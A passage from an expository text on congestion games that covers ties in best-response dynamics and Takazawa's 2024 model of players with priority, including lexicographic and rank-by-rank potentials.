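They also state that every sequence of best responses ends. This needs a condition on ties, because the players are indifferent to a provider that costs exactly 2, which makes every move in the cycle above a best response. The theorem holds if players do not change their use of a provider when they are indifferent to it. Each provider then works like a game with two roads, "use it" and "stay out", and Milchtaich's argument for two roads rules out a cycle. If the cost of the providers at 2 is lowered to 1.99, all four moves are still improvements, but only the third is still a best response. The game then has no potential of any kind,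 although best responses always reach an equilibrium.

### Players with priority

Some users of a resource can also have priority over others, as when an ambulance delays other vehicles but they do not delay it. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (Takazawa, 2024) gives each resource a ranking of the players, possibly with ties. A player's cost for using a resource depends on how many of its users rank above that player and how many rank equally. This cost never falls when either number rises, or when higher-ranked users replace equally ranked ones.

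Contributions between players of different rank do not balance, but Takazawa proves that single-resource games have a dictionary-order potential if all players have the same cost functions, even if the resources rank the players differently. The potential lists costs from lowest to highest. Players of equal rank contribute the costs they would have if they arrived one at a time, as in Rosenthal's potential. A player who moves can raise the costs only of players ranked below it, whose costs were already at least as high as the mover's new cost. The move therefore adds an entry lower than any it removes or raises, with rank breaking ties.

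If the players are ranked in the same way at every resource, an equilibrium exists whatever strategies are available to them. The highest-ranked players are unaffected by those below them, so they play a Rosenthal game among themselves. Once they have settled, the next rank does the same, and so on. The list of Rosenthal potentials, one for each rank from the top down, is a generalized ordinal potential, as with the ranked cost shares earlier.

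Takazawa proves that single-resource games with personal cost functions still have an equilibrium, even if the resources rank the players differently. These games may not have a potential, because Milchtaich's three-driver cycle can occur in the special case where all players rank equally. If all resources use the same ranking, a short sequence of improving moves leads from any outcome to an equilibrium, but the players have to move in an order that depends on their ranks.
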